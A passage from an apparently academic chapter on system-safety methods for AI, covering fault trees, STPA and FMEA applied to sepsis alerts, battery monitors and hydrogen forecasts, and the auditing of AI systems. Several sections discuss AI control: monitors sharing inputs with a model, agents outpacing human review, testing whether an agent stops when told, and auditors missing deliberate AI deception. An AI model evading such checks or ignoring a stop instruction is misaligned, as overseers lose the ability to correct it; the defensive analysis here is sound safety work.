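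Suppose that a baby with sepsis gets a low score. No alarm sounds, the doctor waits, and treatment starts too late. (This case and its numbers are invented.)

The missed case is part of a component failure if the model does not do what its developers specified. No model catches every case, so the specification has to state a rate, such as detecting at least 90 per cent of sepsis cases. One missed baby cannot show that the model falls short, because a model that detects exactly 90 per cent still misses one case in ten. If the hospital has had 40 cases, such a model would miss six or more about one time in five, so six misses could easily be bad luck. It would miss ten or more only about one time in 200, so ten misses would be good evidence of a failure.

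The missed case points to a requirements flaw if the model meets an unsafe specification. A detection rate of 90 per cent may be too low for a ward where doctors test only the babies who set off the alarm. The specification may also rest on a false assumption about the patients. For example, the developers may have measured the rate at one hospital and claimed it for all premature babies, but this baby was on a kind of breathing support that hospital never used.

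If the developers excluded such babies in writing and the ward scored them anyway, the error counts as operator handling. So does a manager's decision to raise the alarm threshold because staff complained of false alarms. But an exclusion on page 60 of a manual offers little protection if the screen still displays a score for the baby. The developers could have required the software to withhold the score.

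| Fact to establish | Component failure | Requirements flaw | Operator handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated error rate | Errors clearly exceed it in the intended patients | The model meets it, but it is too high for the way the ward uses the alarm | Staff changed the threshold, so it no longer applies |
| Stated conditions of use | The baby met them, and they were sound | They were missing or too broad | The baby fell outside them |
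| Instructions to staff | They do not bear on this | They did not explain that silence is no proof of health | They explained it, and staff relied on silence anyway |

If the developers stated no error rate and no conditions of use, nobody can show that the model failed, however bad its output was. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer writing for the security company Trail of Bits, uses a standard definition of failure that includes a system's inability to perform "within specified limits". That definition cannot be applied when no limits were specified, and the flaw is then the missing specification.

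Rismani, Dobbe and Moon sort unsafe control actions into three categories: malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and poor communication between teams. They count an incorrect sepsis alarm as a malfunction. This scheme is good enough for finding hazards, but it does not show whether the alarm was within the accepted error rate. It also groups a developer's badly chosen threshold with a user's misuse, although the two need different remedies.

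A fatal crash in Florida in 2016 shows how much the stated limits matter. A Tesla using Autopilot did not brake for a lorry crossing the highway. The NTSB found that the system "was not designed to, and could not," identify a lorry crossing its path (quoted in Dobbe, 2022, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*), so by that account nothing failed. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the lorry's white side against a bright sky, which suggests instead that a working function had failed that day. The NTSB also found that the design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods and use Autopilot against Tesla's guidance, so both the requirements and the driver's handling contributed.

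### Error rates in a fault tree

Khlaaf argues that fault trees and FMEA are unsuitable for AI because engineers developed them for random hardware failures, whereas software failures are systematic. Engineers also cannot predict a trained model's behaviour by inspecting its design, as they can with a relay circuit, because the design determines how the model learns but not what it learns.

She is right that a model does not wear out and that no handbook lists its failure rate. It does not follow that a fault tree can have no number for it. Developers can measure how often a model is wrong on test cases, and an analyst can use that figure if the test cases resemble the ones the model will meet. The difficulty is that the figure depends on the mix of cases:

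P(error) = Σ P(condition) × P(error given that condition).

Suppose the sepsis model misses 5 per cent of cases among babies like those in its training data and 40 per cent among other babies. If the other babies account for 2 per cent of sepsis cases, the model misses 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.40, or 5.7 per cent overall. If the hospital becomes a regional centre and the other babies' share of cases rises to 20 per cent, the model misses 12 per cent, more than double the earlier rate, although the model has not changed. The analyst should therefore treat the error rate in a fault tree as a property of the model and the ward together, and recalculate it when the mix of patients changes.

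A single average error rate also doesn't show which patients are at risk. A pump that fails once in 1,000 demands fails more or less at random, but a model tends to repeat its errors on similar inputs. If a score misses a baby at risk, running it again will not correct the error.

### Copies and monitors that share errors

Like two computers running the same program, two copies of a model will normally make the same error on the same input, so a second copy adds almost no protection. A different model trained on the same data gives partial protection. Suppose each model misses one case in 10, and the second misses half of the cases that the first misses. Both models will then miss the same case one time in 20, compared with one in 100 if their errors were independent. Engineers can measure this overlap by running both models on the same test cases. Different names or suppliers are not enough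 to show that the models' errors are independent.

A more promising arrangement pairs the model with a simpler monitor. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, studied a neural network that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. They propose a *safety cage*, a monitor built without machine learning that checks voltage and temperature and blocks dangerous estimates. Engineers can apply strict conventional methods to the monitor and rely less on the network.

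Skoglund and colleagues list fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP among the methods that engineers can reuse for AI, though their own analysis did not include a fault tree. They took the standard failure modes of a sensor, such as a reading that sticks or drifts, and worked out which ones the monitor could handle and which ones the network's developers had to address. A simple fault tree shows why that division needs care. The network uses voltage, current and temperature, so it shares two inputs with its monitor. Let M be an error of the network's own, N a fault of the monitor's own, and V a wrong voltage reading that misleads both. The battery overcharges if

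T = (M + V) × (N + V) = V + MN.

This has the same form as the equation for two pumps on one power supply. A faulty voltage reading is a minimal cut set by itself, so a separate voltage sensor for the monitor might improve safety more than a better network would.

Skoglund and colleagues then tested how the network responded to bad readings. In each run they fixed one binary digit of an input at 0 or 1 and compared the charge estimates with those from clean data. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. Larger distortions in the data did not always cause larger errors in the estimates. Digits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature readings most but changed the estimates least. A short test with a full battery would have missed one stuck digit in the voltage, which had no effect until the charge fell below about 44 per cent because the correct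 digit had the same value until then.

These results are useful for an FMEA because an engineer could not have worked out the effects of each fault from a drawing of the network. They cover only part of the hazard. The network's training data came from six discharge cycles, and the experiments also used a discharging battery, but overcharging happens during charging. The researchers left testing the monitor itself for later work.

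### A forecast for hydrogen operators

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, used STPA's view of safety as a control problem to design an aid for operators who refuel ships with hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, a set of neural networks estimates the size of the leak from the first ten seconds of sensor readings, and a second model uses that estimate to forecast how the gas will spread. The operators can then start ventilation or slow the refuelling before hydrogen makes up 4 per cent of the air, the level at which it can burn.

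An emergency shutdown system without any AI closes the valves automatically at that level. In the control structure that Flehmig and colleagues drew, the forecast only advises the operators and cannot block the shutdown. This is the best feature of the design, since an error in either model leaves the automatic shutdown intact. But although the forecast and the shutdown system do not depend on each other's software, the forecast uses copies of the shutdown system's sensor readings. If the sensors read low, the operators get a reassuring forecast and the automatic shutdown does not start.

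The second model also depends on the first model's estimate of the leak's size. When the researchers gave the second model the true size, its forecasts were wrong by 1.8 percentage points of hydrogen on average. With the first model's estimate, the average error rose to 2.5 points. That is more than half of the 4 per cent level that the operators are watching for, although the average includes many readings well above that level, and errors near it may be smaller. The uncertainty ranges given with the forecasts were cautious, as ranges meant to contain 95 per cent of the measurements contained 99 per cent.

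The direction of an error matters as much as its size, because an operator might wait to act if a leak is underestimated. Flehmig and colleagues describe their leak estimates as slightly too low on average, but by their definition of the error, the figure they report would make the estimates slightly too high. An analyst would have to resolve this discrepancy before relying on the forecast.

They recommend manual supervision for leaks above 1 gram per second, for which they had little data. But operators need the first model to tell them the size of a leak. If it underestimates a large leak, they can't tell from the estimate that the leak is outside the tested range. The safety of this condition of use therefore depends heavily on the design's separate check for unfamiliar inputs. The data came from experiments in a channel 5.8 metres long and from simulations of it, so the system would need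 retraining for a real ship.

Flehmig and colleagues also consider whether engineers could accept an AI system because it has worked well in the past, which safety standards permit for some conventional software. The engineers must document the conditions of use, show a low enough rate of dangerous failures, and show that any differences in the new use are harmless. Updates make this difficult. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, an engineer needs about 3,000 representative uses without a failure. If the developers retrain the model, those 3,000 uses are evidence about the old version. The engineer has to start again or show that the change cannot matter, which is hard for a model that nobody can fully inspect.

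### What changes in the process model

For the train door, Thomas could list the conditions that the controller's process model had to include, such as whether the train was moving, and check every combination. A trained model has no such list. Its process model is spread over thousands or billions of fitted numbers and may depend on input features that nobody has thought of. Analysts can still list the situations in which a given output would be dangerous, because that depends on the world outside the model. The last step, explaining why the model would give that output, is less reliable.

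The mental model that supervisors have of the AI can also be wrong. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, list ways this can happen. Supervisors may overestimate what the AI can do and rely on it for a task beyond its abilities. They may not notice that the inputs no longer resemble the training data, or that an update has changed the AI's behaviour. For example, doctors who have learned to discount one kind of sepsis alarm may keep doing so after an update has made it reliable.

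Rismani, Dobbe and Moon adapted STPA for AI in three main ways. They counted social harms, such as loss of privacy, among the losses, let an AI system's place in the control structure vary with its use, and added scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace existing safeguards. In their three cases, the usual explanations for unsafe commands still applied, including missing feedback and wrong beliefs. Their claim that conventional STPA does not typically consider changing abilities is too strong, since Leveson has long emphasised that systems change after their designers finish with them. The reminder is still worthwhile, because a model can change overnight and look the same on the screen.

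An AI system's place in the control structure can change even if its software does not. The sepsis alarm is only advisory as long as doctors may ignore it. If a hospital requires them to act on every alert, the alarm in effect controls them. An analyst who drew the control structure from the product brochure would miss this change.

Dobbe's 2022 chapter sets out four conditions for control: the controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and an adequate model of the process. He applies them to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a system that classified people by risk, and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. In his view, the model left out how a false accusation would affect a family's finances and health. With a better classifier, the authorities would have accused fewer innocent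 families, but those they did accuse would still have had no adequate way to contest the result.

### FMEA and STPA on text-to-image models

The fullest side-by-side application of the older and newer methods to AI is a study of text-to-image models. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) interviewed eight people who built or evaluated such models and held workshops with 15 artists. They then applied FMEA, the older method, and STPA, the newer one, to several stages of the models' development and use.

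The FMEA of training-data filtering covered six steps and identified 22 ways they could go wrong. Twelve had clear social or ethical consequences, such as sexual images slipping through a filter and reappearing in the model's output. One that was new to the researchers was that a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words used by particular social groups, so the finished model would serve artists from those groups badly.

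The STPA of the same stage also produced 22 entries, each an unsafe control action. It included the problem with new English words and added problems between teams. For instance, the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements might send them too late for the product team to build the filters. At the next stage, where developers combine the image model with filters for requests and pictures, the researchers listed 14 failure modes and 16 unsafe control actions.

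The totals do not show which method is better, because a failure mode and an unsafe control action are different units. The difference in content is more informative, but it depended partly on what the researchers included in each analysis. Their FMEA listed only the filtering steps. If they had also listed agreeing on the requirements as a step, agreeing on them too late would have been an obvious failure mode. STPA made this omission less likely because the researchers had to draw the teams as controllers before they could begin.

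Both analyses found problems without detailed knowledge of how the model works internally, which is encouraging for organisations that buy models from someone else. The researchers call the work a proof of concept. The same person led both analyses of each stage, nobody on the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and nobody compared the lists with harms that later occurred.

### Models with no complete specification

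The sepsis model has one task, so its developers could in principle write a full specification. A *general-purpose model*, such as one that answers questions, writes programs and summarises medical notes, has no fixed set of tasks. Its developers can prohibit some outputs and test some tasks, but they cannot state the correct behaviour for every use that customers will find. Many of its errors are hard to classify because no specification covers what the model should have done.

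Khlaaf proposes assessing each use separately. She borrows the term *operational design domain* from automated driving, where it means the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly, such as motorways in clear weather. She points out that aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. A company using a general-purpose model for medical notes would state who will use it, on which patients' records and through what software, and then look for hazards within those limits. Those limits provide the facts needed to classify an error and a definite top event for fault-tree analysis.

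Rismani, Dobbe and Moon had to narrow their analysis of text-to-image models in the same way. "Use of the demo" was too vague for them to judge which hazards anybody could control, so they instead analysed how an artist makes and publishes a storyboard for a video. The artist chooses the request and decides whether to publish the picture. This approach covers only the uses somebody has chosen to analyse, and users can easily go beyond them.

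STPA and similar methods can also reveal gaps in the organisation around a general-purpose model. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to draw the control structure of a typical developer of the most advanced AI, one that uses its own models for programming and research. For four duties, the documents named nobody who would carry them out:

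- maintaining the policy on what the models may access;
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter;
- pausing or restricting a model's use;
- reporting incidents.

The documents also described technical barriers, such as lists of permitted commands, without identifying who wrote and revised the lists. One named body could extend a model's use, but none had the duty to reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues note that a company may have assigned these duties internally without publishing this. The finding still matters to outsiders, who cannot check whether a duty is being carried out without knowing who holds it.

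Carlucci and colleagues do not use fault trees because, in their view, the method traces losses to the failure of individual parts, but the handbooks show that this description is too narrow. Their better reason is that a fault tree needs a definite event at the top, and a gradual weakening of supervision may not have one. They expect other analysts to draw different control structures from the same documents, and present their own as one defensible version.

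### Whether safety belongs to the model or the system

Dobbe and Khlaaf hold that safety is a property of the whole system and that nobody can demonstrate it from the model alone. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) criticises the 2025 International AI Safety Report for defining safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs. He considers this a form of reliability, which engineers can measure in a component. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but airlines use them safely because crews receive new measurements and train for sudden changes. Khlaaf adds that a model that does what its makers intend can still cause harm, because what they intend may be unsafe. She therefore objects to equating safety with *alignment*, the effort to make AI follow human goals and values.

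Other researchers put the model at the centre. Barrett and colleagues describe work that locates the danger in what advanced AI is able to do and proposes to limit those abilities, as well as calls for AI that is provably safe. The case for this view is strongest for *agents*, models that carry out long tasks by choosing their own steps:

1. Nobody can list in advance all the steps that an agent might take.
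2. No specification or safeguard will therefore cover them all.
3. An agent can act faster than people can check its work.
4. What the agent tends to do in unforeseen situations therefore decides whether it causes harm.

The first three steps are convincing, and system-safety researchers provide some of the evidence for them. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is short enough given how fast agents work. An agent that changed a company's software once a minute would make 30 changes before anyone reviewed the first. The fourth step goes too far, because the harm also depends on what the agent can access. An agent without access to the software that customers use cannot damage that software directly, whatever its tendencies.

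The last step of Dobbe's argument has a similar weakness. He is right that a test of the sepsis model cannot show that a ward is safe, since the test does not cover what the doctors will do when no alarm sounds. From this he concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, but it follows only that nobody can establish safety for every use at once. A hospital could still show that a general-purpose model is safe enough for one task with particular staff and safeguards. Dobbe nearly accepts this, since his answer to whether such systems are fundamentally unsafe is only "In some ways, yes".

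He also gives too little weight to how widely one model's properties can spread. If thousands of organisations use the same model, a dangerous tendency in it is a common cause that can make many carefully designed systems fail together. The model's tendencies also determine how it behaves in situations the specification doesn't cover. A model test can therefore be enough to rule out a use, but not to approve one.

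*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) warns that analysts draw the boundaries of AI systems too narrowly and lack theories for establishing how the AI will behave. Modelling a wider control structure does not supply the missing theory, but it can show analysts which behaviour to test. For example, if a company relies on an employee to stop an agent mid-task, its engineers have to test whether the agent, with the tools and permissions it will have at work, stops promptly when told to.

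## Auditing a socio-technical system that contains AI

An *audit* is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria by someone with a defined degree of independence. A hospital that uses an AI model to warn staff about sepsis, for example, might commission an audit to find out whether the warnings make its patients safer. The auditor would have to examine the model, the staff and the hospital's management together, because a weakness in any of them could make the warnings useless.

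### What an audit requires

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, take their conditions for a proper audit from aerospace, where companies have audited how an aircraft's parts work together since the 1960s:

- The auditor is independent and comes from outside the organisation.
- The auditor follows a traceable procedure from a standard or certification scheme, so that other people can check each conclusion.
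- The evidence comes from the same level as the requirement, so a requirement on the whole system needs a test of the whole system.

The condition about evidence is easy to overlook. A hospital may require prompt treatment for every patient with sepsis, but testing the model on old records shows only how well it sorts those records, not whether patients receive prompt treatment. The inspectors who rated the Army helicopter battalion 94 per cent compliant similarly took evidence of one thing as evidence of another.

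### How far AI audits fall short

Davis and colleagues searched six databases in late 2024 for work on AI audits and, with some additions, collected 4,259 documents. Only 58 of these made the connections between a system's parts, users and surroundings central to the audit. That proportion understates how common such audits are, because the total included 1,443 duplicates and academic databases contain few commercial audits. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Over half did not specify an auditor, nearly three-quarters relied on internal auditing, and fewer than 5 per cent cited an established standard or certification.

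Davis and colleagues selected these documents for looking beyond the model, and are too generous in thinking that the documents therefore readily met the condition about evidence. One audit they describe claimed to cover systems for detecting skin cancer but measured only the models' error rates.

Auditors also have few ready-made measures for whole systems. Davis and colleagues cite *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that 57.3 per cent of responsible-AI measures target the model and only 3 per cent the full system. *Measuring What Matters* covers 791 measures of qualities such as fairness, privacy and trust, drawn from 257 papers mostly published between 2017 and 2023. A measure can count under several headings, and a quarter of the measures concerned how users interact with a system's output, so researchers have neglected people less than the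 3 per cent suggests. But most of the full-system measures concerned sustainability, such as total energy use, and are little help in preventing accidents.

Only 213 of the 791 measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Rismani and colleagues also found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of one component to harm users later experienced. An auditor who only chooses from the published measures will therefore learn a lot about the model without learning much about whether it hurts anyone.

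### An audit procedure

An auditor can combine STPA's control structure with the arithmetic of fault trees in six steps:

1. Agree which losses the audit covers and where the system's boundary lies.
2. Draw the control structure as it operates, which may differ from the official chart.
3. For every control action, ask whether the specification requires the right behaviour, whether people can do the handling that the design gives them, and what happens when a part fails.
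4. Draw fault trees for events whose rates somebody can estimate.
5. Test the assumptions behind the answers, and name the person who will watch each one.
6. Give every finding an owner with the authority to act on it.

Each step needs its own evidence. The third step covers requirements flaws, operator handling and component failure together, so the auditor does not have to guess beforehand which matters most.

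| Step | Evidence the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Losses and boundary | A list of losses that managers, staff and patients' representatives accept; an inventory of every model, version and supplier |
| Control structure | Separate drawings by managers and staff; observation of ordinary work; current settings and permissions |
| Required behaviour | The specification, with error rates and conditions of use; results from the place where the system works |
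| Handling | Trials in which staff receive both right and wrong outputs; workloads; records of how often people override the system |
| Failure of a part | Tests that deliberately interrupt data or software; records of past outages; supplier contracts |
| Fault trees | Counts of events and opportunities; evidence on whether the events are independent |
| Assumptions | A written list, with a measurement and a limit for each |
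| Owners | Names, dates and budgets; a later test that shows whether the change worked |

Auditors should take particular care in setting the boundary of an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how auditors of AI companies can be right about what they examined and still misjudge the company. They may audit the safest product and miss a riskier one that only employees use. They may test settings that the company later changes, or approve parts that are safe separately but dangerous together. They may also check the security of a public service but overlook a poorly protected server from which thieves could copy the model. Auditors of a hospital can make the first two mistakes just as easily.

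### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, a company whose software manages patients' records, released a model in 2018 that used those records to predict sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test in 2021. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model detected 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of its positive results were correct.

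The sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.63. The *AUC* is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in tests of the same model elsewhere.

The gap between Epic's claims and these results arose partly because the model's inputs included whether a patient had received antibiotics. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model got credit for predicting what they already suspected. *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* quotes Epic as replying to its critics that "robust clinical workflows and processes" surround such tools and give them their purpose. Epic was right that safety depends on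 the surrounding system, but its defense needed evidence from that system, such as how often nurses acted on alerts and how many patients got earlier treatment as a result.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists the administration of medicines among the model's inputs, so an auditor should still ask how the model uses data on antibiotics.

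Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had trained it locally. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of the cases it could score.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
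|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases with no reliable score before onset | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site, but Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. *The bait and switch* says that Epic had stopped selling its one-size-fits-all model about three years earlier. An auditor therefore has to find out which version a hospital is running before relying on any published result.

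### Working through the sepsis alert

An imaginary hospital uses the second version and gets the same results as Michigan. Its managers and staff agree on two losses: harm from late treatment of sepsis, and harm from unnecessary treatment or from false alerts that take attention away from other patients. Without the second loss, the hospital could make the audit look good by sending an alert for every patient.

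The audit has to cover the laboratory, the records software, the nurses and doctors, the committee that sets the threshold, and Epic, as well as any other AI that supplies the model with information. Davis and colleagues give the example of a commercial language model that summarises patients' records for a second model that predicts clinical risk. An error in the summary could make the second model's prediction wrong even if both models had passed their own tests.

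In the control structure, the model alerts a nurse, who calls a doctor, who orders tests and treatment. Above them, the committee sets the alert threshold and decides how long to silence repeated alerts. The auditor asks each group separately who may change these settings and who learns about a missed case. Missed cases probably go unreviewed if the nurses think the committee reviews them and the committee thinks the doctors do.

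The drawing should also show that alerts can influence the records that people later use to judge them. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient who does not need them, that alert may be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the second version came into use, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

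**Required behaviour.** The alert threshold is part of the specification, and a hospital cannot copy it from another hospital. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory could use 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients, even though the software would have worked as specified. The auditor also has to ask why 60 per cent is acceptable. Wong and colleagues chose that figure to compare hospitals, and a ward that relied on alerts to find sepsis would need a much higher one.

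**Handling.** The percentage of patients flagged understates a nurse's work because nurses deal with alerts one at a time. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that developed within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeats for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but not make them more accurate. The auditor could run a simulated shift with a realistic mix of true and false alerts and measure how many true ones the nurses act on, and how quickly.

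The auditor should also examine records of how often people override the AI. A tool in Toronto left beaches open on most of the days when the water was unsafe. Officials said that a person always made the final decision, but they did not answer questions about how often that person overrode the tool. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) warns of the same problem in medicine, where a nurse who has to check a chatbot may be blamed for not catching its bad advice. If the simulated shift shows that nurses cannot handle the alerts, the auditor should record a flaw in the job's design.

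An audit can test what happens when a part of the system fails. For example, a technician can cut off the laboratory results in a test copy of the software. If the screen then shows "no score", staff know they have to rely on their own judgement. If it keeps showing an old, low score, they may think the patient is safe. Suppliers can fail as well. Davis and colleagues describe an Argentine company, Belo, that lost its access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. A hospital should know how it would find patients with sepsis if its supplier suddenly stopped the service.

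#### A fault tree for the alert

The auditor can now estimate which failures matter most. The first two figures below come from the Michigan results. The others are based on illustrative assumptions that the software fails to deliver 1 per cent of alerts and that staff wrongly dismiss 20 per cent of the correct ones.

| What happens | Out of 100 patients with sepsis |
|---|---|
| The model has no reliable score before onset | 30 |
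| The score stays below the threshold | 28 |
| The software does not deliver the alert | fewer than 1 |
| Staff dismiss the alert | 8 |
| Staff respond to the alert | 33 |

The largest group has no reliable score because the model needs a blood count to judge patients in their first hour, and the laboratory has not yet supplied one. If faster blood tests gave half of these patients a usable score in time, staff would respond to about seven more patients. Raising the model's detection rate from 60 to 70 per cent would add five or six, but would also produce more false alerts if the hospital did it by lowering the threshold. A perfectly reliable computer network would add fewer than one. The laboratory may therefore deserve attention before the model, although a faster test would still come too late for patients who already have sepsis when they arrive.

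A missed alert harms the patient only if the doctors also overlook the illness, so the fault tree needs an AND gate. Suppose that doctors without an alert system would overlook 10 of the 100 patients. If they stayed equally watchful after the hospital introduced the system, they would overlook about 7, or 10 per cent of the 67 for whom the alert did not work. But if they came to rely on the alerts and overlooked 20 per cent of the 67, they would overlook about 13, more than without the system, even though the model's accuracy was the same.

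To find out which is closer to the truth, the hospital has to know how often doctors recognise sepsis when no alert has sounded. Its ordinary data may not show this. The definition that Wong and colleagues used covers only patients who received cultures and antibiotics, so it leaves out those whose sepsis went untreated. The auditor should ask doctors from outside the ward to read a sample of records of patients who died or suddenly got worse. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the model reduced deaths, so the hospital cannot assume that benefit either.

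#### Assumptions and owners

Each of these findings depends on assumptions that can stop being true. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state these assumptions and automatically withdraw a finding when an important assumption no longer holds. For the sepsis alert, the assumptions include the model version, the threshold, the patient mix and the time a blood count takes. A new model version would cancel the finding about the detection rate but not the finding about the laboratory.

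Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, propose treating auditing as a statistical problem, in which auditors continually estimate the risk that a deployed system has broken one of its limits. The number of cases determines how soon they can notice a change. If the model normally catches 60 per cent of the cases it can score, the probability that it would catch 45 or fewer out of 100 by chance is less than one in 500, so that result would be a strong warning. A small hospital with two such cases a week would need almost a year to collect 100. In a month it would have about nine, and an unchanged model would catch four or fewer of them about one time in four. Small hospitals would do better to pool their results or to monitor things they can measure every day, such as how long a blood count takes.

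Auditors should assign every finding to someone who can act on it. "The hospital should improve data quality" makes nobody responsible. It would be more useful to report that 30 per cent of patients with sepsis have no reliable score before onset, make the head of the emergency department responsible for faster blood tests, and set a date for measuring the percentage again. If she does not control the laboratory's budget, the finding should go to someone who does.

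### What outside auditors can see

An auditor with *black-box* access can only give a system inputs and examine its outputs. *White-box* access includes the model's internal workings, and *grey-box* access is in between. Vadlamani and colleagues report that a company's own staff typically have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, regulators have either, and independent researchers and users have only black-box access. The company's staff can therefore see the most of the model but are the least independent. Users may see failures in everyday use that did not occur in testing.

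Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* to show how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company deserves. In January 2026, they published estimates of when each level would be possible.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; mainly black-box access to one system | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
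| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records and interviews | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; inspections at short notice and checks on the hardware itself | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

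They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the third or fourth. They recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some of the contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or other organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. The table is still useful because it requires auditors to state what they could have missed.

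Companies decide much of what outside auditors see. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that most outside assessments relied on public information and products. Companies that granted more access usually did so under individual contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

An agreed scope limits what an audit can find, because the auditor may not learn what lies outside it. At the third level, the auditor would have authority to examine any system or decision, and someone other than the company would pay. Companies' need to protect their secrets does not rule out closer inspection. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have taken part in trials of software meant to protect both sides' information during an evaluation, though only on small systems not in production.

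Evaluators inside an AI company cannot see how a hospital uses its model. They may show that the model behaves differently after an update, but only someone at the hospital can find out whether the nurses know about the change. The company's evaluators and the hospital's auditors need a way to share their findings. Davis and colleagues found that the suppliers of general-purpose models and the companies that build on them rarely worked together on an audit.

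### Legal duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies in stages. Since 2 August 2025, suppliers of general-purpose models have had to document them and give technical information to companies that build products on them. Suppliers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine these suppliers since 2 August 2026.

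There is a duty to inform companies that build on a model, though not a hospital that merely uses the finished product. Davis and colleagues overlook this duty when they complain that no rule specifies how information should pass down the supply chain. Their criticism about finished systems is stronger. They report that only two of the Act's obligations apply directly to systems built on general-purpose models: to mark outputs as artificial in machine-readable form, and to cooperate with the authorities.

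A sepsis alert would more probably fall under the rules for *high-risk* systems, which cover AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. The developer must manage the system's risks throughout its life, build in logging, and design it so that people can oversee it. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents. The simulated shift and the list of assumptions would provide good evidence of compliance with several of these duties.

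The EU AI Act's requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A hospital should check the current text of the Act before planning around any of these dates.

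For some high-risk systems, an outside body must audit the developer's quality management. Davis and colleagues point out that the Act gives little guidance on where in a system to conduct audits, whom to involve and which qualities to evaluate. It is also unclear how much a company can modify a general-purpose model before it takes on the supplier's legal duties. Similarly, a hospital that retrains a sepsis model on its own patients' data should agree in writing with the developer on how much it can change the model before it takes on the developer's responsibilities.

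### Ritual, secrecy and speed

Kroll and colleagues doubt that much of today's AI auditing makes anyone safer. They borrow the phrase "expensive but meaningless rituals" for documents that people prepare only to satisfy a rule. In their view, an organisation can produce a large volume of records that hides a danger, or appoint an official critic who has no influence over decisions. They also question the use of a security test if the company's leaders routinely release products that fail it.

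They mainly criticise audits and documents that concentrate on the model, and they favour traceable records that let investigators connect a system's behaviour to the decisions behind it. But a hospital could also turn the six steps into a ritual by copying last year's control structure and changing the date. A good score from outside inspectors does not protect against this, since Shell Moerdijk had some of the best safety-management scores in its group before the explosion.

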